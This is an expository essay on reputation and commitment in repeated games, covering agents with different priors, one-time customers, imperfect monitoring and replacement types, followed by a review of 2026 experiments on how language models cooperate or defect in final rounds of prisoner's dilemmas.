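The objection also doesn't favour explaining cooperation by assuming the game never ends, since the folk theorem allows the same wide range of equilibria in that case. With the theory of types, the choice between equilibria at least depends on beliefs, which people can investigate.

The appeal to natural types is weaker for AI agents, however, because a company can choose its agent's program, whereas people do not choose their temperament to suit a contract. The supplier's company would earn more from an agent committed to the odd-week pattern than from one committed to tit-for-tat, if customers believed the commitment. A customer's agent therefore has better reason to suspect self-serving commitments in a machine than in a person. Companies could also build agents committed to threats.

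### Agents with different priors

So far, both agents have started from the same prior, and each has known that the other did. Game theorists usually assume this, and a company that built both agents could arrange it. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, argues that agents from separate developers cannot be expected to share a prior unless the developers coordinate. Several priors may be reasonable, and the agents will have little evidence to choose between them before they meet.

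The three-week contract shows what can go wrong when one agent misjudges another's prior. The supplier is a payoff maximiser and assumes the customer gives tit-for-tat a probability of 0.4. It plans to deliver honestly in week one and cheat in week two, and it expects to earn 2.5. But the customer's developer has set the probability at 0.2. Even if the customer predicts the supplier's plan correctly, its best reply is to defect every week, for an expected 1.5. The supplier delivers honestly once, gets cheated and finishes with −0.5. If it had known the customer's prior, it would not have made the honest delivery.

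In a ten-week contract, the same disagreement does less harm. A customer that has a prior of 0.2 and foresees cheating in week nine would cooperate for seven weeks and defect in the eighth, so the supplier would earn 6.5 instead of the 9.5 it expected. Mistakes about the other side's prior can do far more harm when threats are involved. In Clifton's example, one agent carries out a threat because it wrongly expected the other to find it credible.

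Clifton suggests that developers could agree on a method for calculating a shared prior, at least for important dealings. The method might select the probabilities that best fit the data both agents can see. Averaging the agents' reported estimates would not work well, since an agent can gain by misreporting. The supplier, for instance, would want everyone to think that tit-for-tat suppliers are common.

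An agent could also protect itself by treating its own prior with caution, but this can prevent cooperation. In Hashidate's model, a player that distrusts its beliefs acts as if the other were less likely to cooperate. Below a certain level of confidence it defects, even when its original belief was correct and supported cooperation. Similarly, the customer in the supply contract cooperates in week nine at q = 0.4, but would defect if it lowered its estimate to 0.3 to be safe.

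Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, tested whether a poor prior still matters once the agents have watched each other for a while. They used a program that keeps a list of possible types, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans its moves accordingly. The program played 78 two-player games, each repeated many times. Its list always contained ten types, including the true one, and the researchers compared ten ways of setting the prior.

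The program often identified its opponent's type within three to five rounds, and usually within twenty. Its prior still affected its payoffs in the long run, in some cases over 10,000 rounds. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the opponents adapted to those moves, so the games took different courses. Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the prior's effect and sometimes increased it.

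The direction of the effect was fairly predictable. Priors that favoured types the program could earn a lot against tended to raise the program's own payoffs, while priors that favoured types that did well themselves tended to raise the opponent's payoffs and the total. Developers may therefore disagree about priors for reasons unrelated to evidence about the other agent. A company that wants the most for itself has reason to choose a different prior from one that wants the best joint result.

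### When the true type is not on the list

An agent can also go wrong when its list of possible types omits the one it is facing. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed types. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, a type can reach a probability near one because the other listed types fit the evidence worse, even when that type is wrong.

Some errors of this kind are harmless. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that has to match the move of a partner who alternates between left and right. If the agent's list of possible patterns contains only two wrong ones, it may still match the partner early on and finish the task. But if the list contains only the opposite alternation, the agent picks the wrong side every time, yet remains confident that its next move will succeed.

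The customer in the supply contract can fall into a similar trap. Suppose its list contains grim trigger and the payoff maximiser, but the supplier plays tit-for-tat. In week two the customer defects by mistake, and in week three the supplier retaliates. The customer concludes that the supplier will never cooperate again, so it defects from then on. The supplier copies each defection, which confirms the customer's belief. The customer earns nothing from week three onwards, whereas one conciliatory move in week three would have restored cooperation and earned it 7 points by the end of the contract.

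Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test for such cases. The agent generates sequences of moves from the type it believes its partner to be, and compares them with the partner's observed moves. If the two differ too much, it rejects the type. It can then try a new list of types or fall back on a cautious plan, which in the dilemma means defecting. The test was accurate in their experiments. An agent can also add to its list a model that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch, so that the list eventually contains a close match.

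Both remedies need observations, and a ten-week contract provides only ten. They also cannot distinguish types that have behaved alike so far. Albrecht and colleagues prove that an agent whose list includes its partner's true type will eventually predict the partner's moves correctly, but it may never learn which type the partner is. A tit-for-tat supplier and an imitator make identical deliveries for most of a long contract, so the customer can predict every delivery correctly up to then and still not know whether the supplier will cheat at the end.

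## How long a reputation lasts

A customer that buys only once needs to predict just one delivery. It doesn't matter to that customer whether the supplier is committed or only imitating, because the customer will be gone before an imitator has reason to stop. Reputations are easier to analyse when each customer buys only once, and the theory puts a definite limit on how long customers can keep doubting a supplier that behaves well.

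### One supplier and many one-time customers

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a patient player that meets a sequence of opponents, each of which plays once and sees everything that happened before. A buyer-seller game from Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrates their result. Suppose a supplier sells to a different restaurant each week. The restaurant orders a custom box for its own menu or a standard box, and the supplier either packs it with care or cuts corners. The table lists the supplier's payoff first.

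| | Custom box | Standard box |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier takes care** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Supplier cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The supplier gets one more point by cutting corners than by taking care, whatever the restaurant orders. The restaurant prefers the custom box if it thinks the chance that the supplier will take care is above one half. In a single sale between payoff maximisers, the supplier cuts corners, the restaurant orders the standard box and each gets one point.

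Let q be the prior probability that the supplier is committed to taking care every week, and suppose that it takes care every week whether or not it is committed.

1. Call a week doubtful if that week's restaurant puts the chance of care below a threshold t, which is 0.5 in this game.
2. When the restaurant turns out to be wrong, Bayes' rule divides the supplier's reputation by the chance the restaurant had given to care. That chance was below t, so the reputation grows by a factor of more than 1/t.
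3. Careful packing never lowers the reputation in other weeks. After k doubtful weeks, it is therefore at least q/tᵏ.
4. A probability cannot exceed 1, so k cannot exceed ln(q)/ln(t).

With q = 0.01 and t = 0.5, the formula gives 6.6, so there can be at most six doubtful weeks. In the slowest case, the reputation doubles with each doubtful week, rising from 0.01 to 0.64 after the sixth. From then on, every restaurant thinks care is more likely than not and orders the custom box.

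| Prior q | Most doubtful weeks if customers need to be 50% sure | Most doubtful weeks if customers need to be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 43 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 65 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 131 |

Doubtful weeks can come at any time or not at all. If restaurants expect imitators to take care too, they order custom boxes from the start and the supplier's reputation stays at 0.01. As Wolitzky points out, constant good behaviour only has to convince people that it will continue, not that the supplier is committed.

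The limit applies in every Nash equilibrium and so sets a minimum for the supplier's payoff. A payoff-maximising supplier can always choose to take care every week, which earns it 0 in at most six weeks and 2 in all the others. If it values each week's payoff at 99 per cent of the previous week's, its weighted average is at least 1.88, even if the weeks that earn 0 all come first. Its equilibrium plan must earn at least that much. If customers knew that the supplier was a payoff maximiser, a patient supplier's average could be anything from 1 to 2.

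The floor also doesn't depend on which other types the restaurants suspect, as long as they give the careful type some probability.

### Why one-time customers do not cooperate in the dilemma

The supplier in this game benefits from a reputation for care because a restaurant that expects care wants to order the custom box. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that expects cooperation does best by defecting, so a supplier that convinced everyone it would cooperate would get −0.5 every week. If it could commit to a single move, it would choose defection, which yields 0. Mailath and Samuelson note that the reputation result then guarantees the supplier no more than it could get anyway.

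A reputation for tit-for-tat does not help either, because a one-time customer will be gone before the supplier can retaliate, and the supplier could only punish the next customer, which has done nothing wrong. The one-time customer would have to be made unable to cheat, for example by paying into a third party's account in advance. Only the supplier could then cheat, and a reputation for honest delivery would be worth having.

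Even then, customers must buy before they can learn anything. In Mailath and Samuelson's *purchase game*, a customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only if the customer does. In some equilibria, nobody buys and the firm earns nothing, even though customers assign some probability to its being committed to high effort. Without a purchase, customers never find out how the firm would have behaved. A new trading agent may face the same problem in a market where customers can go elsewhere.

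### When both players plan ahead

In the supply contract, both the customer and the supplier are long-lived. Even if such a customer is certain that the supplier will cooperate next week, it may not respond as the supplier would like, because it worries about how the supplier will react in later weeks.

Mailath and Samuelson give an example of an endless game in which both players can get 10 per round. In every second round, however, the customer makes a move that gives itself 9 and the supplier, say, −7. It does this because it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the supplier is a peculiar type, which cooperates only as long as this pattern continues and otherwise turns hostile for good. If the customer stopped, it would get 10 from the other types and at most 1 from the peculiar type, so its expected payoff would be at most 9.1, less than the 9.5 it averages by continuing. The customer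 therefore never finds out whether the supplier is the peculiar type, and a supplier that cooperates in every round averages 1.5 instead of 10.

A weaker guarantee remains if the supplier is far more patient than the customer. In *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996) derive a payoff floor for a player that might be committed to the same move in every round, which is generally lower than the floor against one-time opponents. In the dilemma this floor is 0, which a supplier can secure anyway by always defecting.

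Noise can restore a strong guarantee. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) assumes that the more patient player sees the other's moves only imperfectly. Noise therefore occasionally triggers every reward and punishment in the patient player's plan, so the opponent learns how that player reacts and doesn't fear responses it has never seen. Against an opponent that plans ahead, tit-for-tat is a better commitment than constant defection.

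However, tit-for-tat is not the best commitment for the more patient player. Celentani and colleagues analyze a prisoner's dilemma with a = 2 and b = −1, in which each move has a small probability ε of being switched to the other. If both players are patient but one is much more patient than its opponent, the more patient player gets close to 1.5 − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium. It can get this much by alternating between cooperation and defection while the opponent always cooperates, which leaves the opponent with little more than it would get from mutual defection. The result requires the opponent to give some probability to the more patient player being committed to each plan with a limited memory, including self-serving plans. A stronger reputation can therefore lead to a very unequal division of the gains.

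When both players are equally patient, even a shared interest may not be enough for reputation to secure cooperation. Wolitzky describes a game in which both players get 1 if they choose a particular action together and 0 otherwise. If each player has only a small chance of being committed to that action, and both are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which their average payoffs are almost 0. A patient player is willing to spend longer convincing the other that it is committed, but an equally patient opponent can also wait longer before responding.

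The players in the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues are also equally patient, but their game has a known end, which helps to sustain cooperation. If a supplier reveals itself as a payoff maximiser in a contract with a known end, it can expect only mutual defection afterwards, whereas many different equilibria could follow in an endless contract.

### When customers see deliveries imperfectly

So far, each restaurant has known whether the supplier took care in the past. But food can spoil despite careful packing, and carelessly packed food can arrive fresh. Suppose a box arrives fresh two times in three if the supplier takes care and one time in three if it cuts corners, and restaurants see only whether past boxes were fresh.

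Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that a payoff maximiser cannot keep a reputation for care indefinitely in such a market. In any Nash equilibrium, customers almost surely learn its type in the end. The theorem covers reputations for any behaviour that would not be an equilibrium in a single sale, as long as the signals are noisy but informative and customers have one best response to the committed type. The proof works by contradiction:

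1. Suppose restaurants never become sure that the supplier is uncommitted, even after an unlimited number of deliveries. They must then expect both types to behave almost identically, because any lasting difference would show up in the share of fresh boxes.
2. They therefore expect care from either type and order custom boxes. After such a long record, one more bad box hardly changes their minds.
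3. The supplier eventually realises that restaurants will go on ordering custom boxes for a long time, whatever happens to the next delivery.
4. Cutting corners now gains it one point and costs it almost nothing later, so a payoff maximiser cuts corners.
5. The restaurants can work this out too. They can no longer expect both types to behave identically, which contradicts the first step.

One careless delivery does little damage to a supplier's reputation, but restaurants can detect a pattern over many. The next table assumes that restaurants initially see a 50 per cent chance that the supplier is committed, and that they know how often an uncommitted supplier would cut corners. These rates are illustrative and are not derived from an equilibrium.

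| How often an uncommitted supplier cuts corners | Reputation after one bad box | Approximate number of deliveries before its reputation falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every second delivery | 40% | 80 |
| Every fifth delivery | 45% | 470 |
| Every twentieth delivery | 49% | 7,400 |

At one delivery a week, the supplier that cheats every twentieth time could keep a useful reputation for more than a century. An agent that makes a thousand similar sales a day would lose the same kind of reputation in about a week, if customers could see all the results.

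Without noise, a reputation can last forever. A single careless delivery then proves that the supplier is uncommitted, and customers can respond by ordering standard boxes from then on. Cripps and colleagues stress that their result depends on noise, because noise lets a supplier cheat occasionally without exposing itself. Better inspection can therefore change how long a reputation lasts, as well as how quickly customers catch a cheat.

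Under suitable conditions, the long-run result holds when the customer is also long-lived. It is consistent with the 1982 proof because that proof assumes that both players see every move exactly and that the contract ends on a known date.

### Early gains and later losses

A supplier can profit greatly from a reputation that is certain to disappear. Suppliers might value each week's payoff at 99.9 per cent of the previous week's, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent a year. If restaurants knew that such a supplier was a payoff maximiser, the noisy market would have only one equilibrium outcome, in which the supplier always cuts corners and earns an average payoff of 1. If restaurants instead start with a probability of 0.01 that the supplier is the careful type, its average payoff is at least 1.84 in every Nash equilibrium, by Mailath and Samuelson's formula.

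This average is a forecast made in the first week, and it depends mostly on the early weeks, with everything after week 5,000 making up less than 1 per cent of the total. The theorem of Cripps and colleagues holds the supplier's patience fixed and describes what happens as the weeks continue without limit. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which a patient supplier expects an average above 1.75 at the start, even though it will almost certainly end up cutting corners every week while restaurants order standard boxes.

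The later weeks matter to the customers who buy in them, and to anyone designing a market meant to last. Cripps and colleagues add that an observer often cannot tell how old a relationship is. A good record in the first few hundred deliveries is weak evidence of how a payoff maximiser will behave after many thousands.

### Renewing the doubt

Customers eventually learn the supplier's type because it never changes. Cripps and colleagues therefore suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing uncertainty about the type. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) assume that a new player occasionally replaces the long-lived one without the opponents noticing. They derive two lower bounds on the long-lived player's payoff, one at the start of the game and one that holds after any history.

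Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each week that a new supplier takes over, and a 1 per cent chance that any new supplier is committed to taking care. Then, however bad the record, there is at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the current supplier is a newly arrived committed one, which is enough for a very patient supplier to rebuild its reputation. The table compares the guaranteed averages in the noisy market, using Mailath and Samuelson's version of the formulas and the same patience as before.

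| | Guaranteed average at the start | Guaranteed average after any history |
|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 1.84 | No guarantee above 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of replacement each week | 1.80 | 1.56 |

Replacements slightly reduce what a supplier is guaranteed at the start, but they make a large part of it permanent. This permanent guarantee weakens as the chance of a new committed supplier shrinks, so replacements must not be too rare relative to the supplier's patience.

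These floors protect the supplier's payoff but not the customer's. Mailath and Samuelson describe another model with replacements, in which the supplier's reputation cycles. A payoff maximiser builds its reputation, cuts corners at an unpredictable moment and starts again. Until the reputation passes one half, each restaurant faces a 50% chance that the supplier will be careless. Similar cycles occur if the supplier is never replaced but customers see only its most recent deliveries. In one such model, the supplier cheats whenever its visible record is clean, then behaves better until customers can no longer see the offence.

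Customers' fear that a good supplier might turn bad can also sustain its effort. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that tries to show customers it is not an inept type, which never makes an effort. If types never change, customers may become so sure of the firm's competence that one more good result makes no difference, and the firm stops trying. If an inept firm might take over at any time, customers keep watching for signs of the change. A competent firm then has a lasting reason to make an effort, provided that the effort is not too burdensome.

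Changes of AI model could play this role for trading agents. A deployer can replace the model behind an agent without telling its customers, and if versions differ in how reliably they cooperate, customers would have reason to keep doubting. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding about AI. The theory also assumes that customers do not see replacements, that each replacement is independent of the others, and that the newcomer's type is random. Real model changes may not meet these conditions. AI developers often announce new versions, and one update can affect thousands of agents at once. A deployer would also choose the new model for its own purposes, so customers might have little reason to expect a committed cooperator.

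### A reputation for keeping promises

The committed supplier in the earlier examples takes care every week, even when care is unusually expensive. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a more flexible type. Each period, it announces what it intends to do, choosing the announcement that maximises its own payoff, and then keeps its word. An opportunistic type has the same payoffs but can lie.

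In their example, a firm sells to one-time customers and earns 1 from a customer that trusts it to provide high quality. In some periods high quality costs more, and the firm loses 1 by providing it. Suppose costs are normal in 80 per cent of periods. A firm that maintains a reputation for always providing high quality averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A firm that customers trust to keep its word can announce low quality in the expensive periods and earn 0 instead of losing 1, so it averages 0.8.

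The possibility of an honest type does not always secure this. Customers may take an offer of high quality as a sign that the firm is dishonest. Honest firms then avoid making such offers, so customers never find out whether their belief is wrong, and everyone ends up with low quality and a payoff of 0. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that such equilibria can exist when the firm is always free to choose either quality.

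A little uncertainty about what the firm can do rules them out. Suppose that in 1 per cent of periods it can provide only high quality, perhaps because of an inspection, and in another 1 per cent only low quality, perhaps because a worker is ill. An honest firm must then sometimes announce high quality, so customers cannot treat the offer as proof of dishonesty. If they still doubt it, they learn something each time the firm keeps its word, so their doubts can last only a limited number of periods. In the example, a sufficiently patient firm of either type averages at least 0.78 in every Nash equilibrium.

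Honesty is easier to specify than a plan for every circumstance. Customers need only a record of whether the supplier kept its promises, and the supplier can make a new promise when something unexpected happens. This could help where a contract has gaps, as in the agents' catering contracts, which didn't mention spoilage. An honest type is also plausible in people. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants kept their word to live up to others' expectations.

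An agent's honesty does not make a one-time customer cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because the customer does best by defecting even when it believes the agent's promise to cooperate.

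## Whether current AI models act like committed types

In a dilemma with a known end, the last round separates a committed cooperator from an imitator, because the imitator has no reputation left to protect and so has reason to defect. Mao and colleagues used this difference to identify their resilient cooperators, and researchers have since run much the same test on language models.

### Three patterns over ten rounds

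*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 51,906 trials across 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, and four of those were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts gave the payoffs, the history of play and the total number of rounds, and used neutral letters for the moves. Nine of the more capable models played only scripted partners, such as tit-for-tat, permanent defectors and players that moved at random. The other 16 also played one another. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

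The next table gives cooperation rates, in per cent, for some of the models in ten-round games. The last two columns cover all rounds after the first.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
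| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56 to 59 per cent of final rounds, which resembles the behaviour of a committed type. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, which resembles the behaviour of an imitator. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected. It is a known defector, because its play reveals from the first round that it is not a committed cooperator.

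Opus 4.6's final-round cooperation rate of 57 per cent could still fit a committed type, because it averages over all partners, including those that never cooperate, and tit-for-tat would also defect against those. If Opus 4.6 responded to its partners in round 10 as it did in general, this rate would mean that about 59 per cent of them had cooperated in round 9. Its behaviour also hardly changed at the end, which is stronger evidence of commitment. It cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round 9 and in 41 in round 10. However, because these figures average over all partners, it could still have defected against some cooperative partners in the last round.

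In a later experiment, reported in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three models played 20-round games with scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with generous partners in the last round of all 90 games. GPT-5.2 always defected against them in the last round, although the models as a group had cooperated with generous partners in 91 per cent of all rounds. On this evidence, Sonnet 4.6 behaves like a committed conditional cooperator and GPT-5.2 like an imitator.

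Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play to the reputation-building in the 1982 model, and a payoff maximiser that was sure it faced tit-for-tat would indeed cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. But Gemini's partners were scripted, so they had no beliefs for its reputation to influence. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini plays as an imitator would, but does not show whether its reputation would sustain cooperation with a partner that was wondering when it would defect.

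GPT-5 Nano's play is not obviously rational either. In the standard version of the dilemma, a player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 14 points over ten rounds, while one that cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 32. Starting with cooperation earns more on average if more than about 5 per cent of partners are conditional cooperators, even if all the others always defect. Several of the scripted partners rewarded cooperation, but a model that always defects cannot discover this.

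### Why the last round has to be stated

These readings depend on the model being told which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected an earlier version of their own work that had overlooked this. The earlier version compared seven models' cooperation in a 15-round repeated dilemma with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. However, the prompts gave only the number of the current round, never the total. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a game of unknown length, so they withdrew the comparison.

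The audit also found that the software had recorded empty answers as defections. A limit on answer length had left some models no room to state a move after their reasoning. Empty answers accounted for 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by one model, Kimi K2. This error explained most of the apparent gradual decline in cooperation. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76 per cent over the game, but among valid answers it started at about 94 per cent and was still at about 90 per cent in the last five rounds.

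Affonso avoided both problems by stating the number of rounds in every prompt and excluding unreadable answers, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

### Commitment or a failure to look ahead

A model that cooperates in a known last round may value cooperation, or it may not respond to the game ending. Affonso leans towards the first explanation for the Claude models, partly because their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round, but cannot rule out the second.

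Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, found that most of the models they tested played the same way whether or not they were told when the game would end. They paired each of the five models with the others and with a copy of itself. When told in the prompt that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 again cooperated in every round, while GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of each game and then defected.

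Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models uses backward induction, but this is not certain for GPT-5. A payoff maximiser that expects its partner to cooperate until the end should defect only in the last round, and four of GPT-5's five partners did cooperate until the end. The other four models are harder to explain as payoff maximisers, because defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

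One possible explanation is that models respond to the description of a game without working through its rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters played differently when it knew the game was finite, but still contributed its usual amount in the final round at all but one of the randomness settings for its answers. The paper suggests that only larger models may be capable of backward induction. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also ignored the known ending.

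Why a model cooperates may not matter to its trading partner. The 1982 proof also holds for a supplier that cooperates out of habit, since the customer only has to predict what the supplier will do on the last delivery. But the cause matters when conditions change, because a habit may disappear as soon as a prompt draws attention to the payoffs.

The clearest evidence of habit comes from a different game, in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Six players started with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe might destroy whatever the players had kept. The researchers varied the probability of this catastrophe from zero to one, and each model played with five copies of itself.

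At zero risk, a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither concern for others nor caution can explain it. Of the five models, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave about 20 units each, their equal share of the target, and Grok 4.20 gave 37.

The models did not simply misunderstand the payoffs. In separate questions, Huynh and colleagues asked which of two plans would earn more at different levels of risk. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually chose the right plan, yet in the game they contributed almost as much when the risk was low as when it was high. A player that strongly disliked risk might do the same, but would contribute nothing at zero risk. At least some models can therefore identify the better-paying plan and still not follow it, so we can't safely infer from a model's cooperation that it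 was unable to work out how to cheat.

Last-round defection can also be a habit. When Qwen3-235B played with five scripted partners that always paid their share, it paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. In almost every game, the group missed its target by that one payment. With a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe if the group missed its target, making the final payment would have left the model with 20 units for certain. Withholding it left 22 units with a 10 per cent chance of keeping them, worth 2.2 on average. Qwen3-235B therefore gave up most of its expected payoff by defecting, although someone who saw only the moves might have taken it for an imitator exploiting its reputation for gain.

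Newer models seem to read the payoffs of a single round correctly. De Melo and colleagues also had their models play a game in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff. An earlier generation of models cooperated in only about 60 per cent of rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated. A misreading of the payoffs is therefore a less likely reason for Sonnet 4.6 to cooperate in the last round of the dilemma. The remaining explanations are a preference for cooperating and a habit of returning cooperation, which we cannot tell apart from the moves alone.

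### How much depends on the prompt

In one respect, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like a committed type, because its plan hardly depended on its payoffs. Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Sonnet 4 always cooperated unless its partner had just cheated it. It kept to this plan under nearly every change the researchers made to the payoffs, and when they raised the chance of the game ending after each round to 50 per cent.

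Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost always and Llama 3.3 switch to grim trigger, while GPT-5 still cooperated some of the time. The instruction "Be a saint" turned four of the five models into unconditional cooperators, which any payoff maximiser could exploit. Sonnet 4's plan thus depended heavily on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the payoffs.

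Huynh and colleagues found something similar at zero risk. Replacing moral language such as "must" and "disaster" with neutral terms made little difference to most models. When the prompt also said that only the player's own payoff mattered, the average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Grok 4.20 still gave almost everything it had.

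Some models behave much more consistently than others when the description of a game changes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game to two models in three ways, without changing the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5's bluffing rate was about 59 per cent under all three descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8 per cent under the original description to 65 and 67 per cent under the other two. Testing a model with a single prompt therefore can't show whether its behaviour is consistent.

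Results for the same model can conflict. Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the ten-round games run by Pal and colleagues. In Affonso's experiment it cooperated only 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. The two experiments used different prompts, partners and settings, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

Gemini 3 is another example. The Pro version looked like a pure imitator in Affonso's games, where it never cooperated in round 10. De Melo and colleagues told their models before each game whether the partner had scored as cooperative or competitive on a questionnaire, and showed them a picture of the partner's face after every round. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with generous partners described as cooperative. When generous partners were described as competitive, it cooperated more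 often if the face showed joy at mutual cooperation and regret after cheating. A payoff maximiser would have defected in every case, because defecting gives the higher payoff in the last round whatever the partner's character.

The candidate for a committed type is therefore the model together with its instructions. A customer that recognises the model behind a supplier's agent still doesn't know what the supplier has told it to do. Earning as much as possible is an obvious instruction for a company to give, and most models in CoopEval defected in single rounds when given such an instruction. Sonnet 4.6's record of last-round cooperation would be much more useful to a trading partner if the model still cooperated in the last round of a long game under the same instruction.

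### From one version to the next

The model can change, not just the instructions. The next table uses Affonso's average cooperation rates to compare models within product lines. The models in each row faced the same kinds of partner.

| Product line | Cooperation rate in successive versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
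| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Opus 4.5 70.4%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9% |

Affonso stresses that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent at OpenAI but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent at Google. The OpenAI figures overstate the change between generations because they end with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than the one they start with, but there is still a large fall within the Mini line alone. The larger OpenAI models and the Google Pro line show no steady trend, so a customer could not have predicted the next version's behaviour by extrapolating from the last change.

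On the reported figures, a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would raise its model's defection rate from 50 to 94 per cent, enough to turn a passable trading partner into a very unreliable one. Affonso says the new model would defect 33 times as often, which cannot be right, because a rate of 50 per cent can at most double.

Average cooperation can also stay nearly the same from one model version to the next while cooperation in the final round, the part that matters for commitment, changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differ by less than two points in overall cooperation, but Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32 per cent of final rounds and Sonnet 4.6 in 59 per cent. A company that checked only the average before updating its agent would have missed the change.

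The comparison between small and large Claude models is less reliable. Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and the larger models about 70 per cent, and Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with capability. But Haiku also played other models, many of which defected, and its partners had cooperated in the previous round only about half the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.6's partners. A conditional cooperator would cooperate less often with such partners even if it were just as willing to cooperate.

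The estimates for the larger models are also rough, because each model played every scripted partner only once in each game. Their averages have margins of error of 6 to 10 points.

Developers have since released newer models, including the GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite that Huynh and colleagues tested, and the current flagship models are newer still. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed close to its fair share at every positive level of risk, so unlike GPT-5 Nano, it did not always defect. But the game it played was not a prisoner's dilemma, so its score cannot be added directly to OpenAI's row in the table.

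### How models respond to fixed partners

The theory also requires the other player to respond to commitment, by cooperating with a likely tit-for-tat player and cheating an unconditional cooperator. Many recent models cooperate with the first kind of player but don't cheat the second. The larger Claude models cooperated in every round with Affonso's unconditional cooperator, although defecting would have given them a higher payoff. They returned their partner's cooperation even when their own moves could not affect it.

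Two such players would be good partners because they would cooperate with each other without any need for reputation. For the same reason, their cooperation does not confirm the 1982 explanation. A customer's agent that returns cooperation by habit will pay an honest supplier even if it has not considered what kind of supplier it faces.

Extortionate partners are a more revealing test. They cheat often but cooperate just enough that the other player still does better in the long run by giving in. The three newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated in only 18 per cent of rounds with extortionate partners, compared with 91 per cent with generous ones. Their written explanations often described this as tit-for-tat and as a way to avoid rewarding exploitation.

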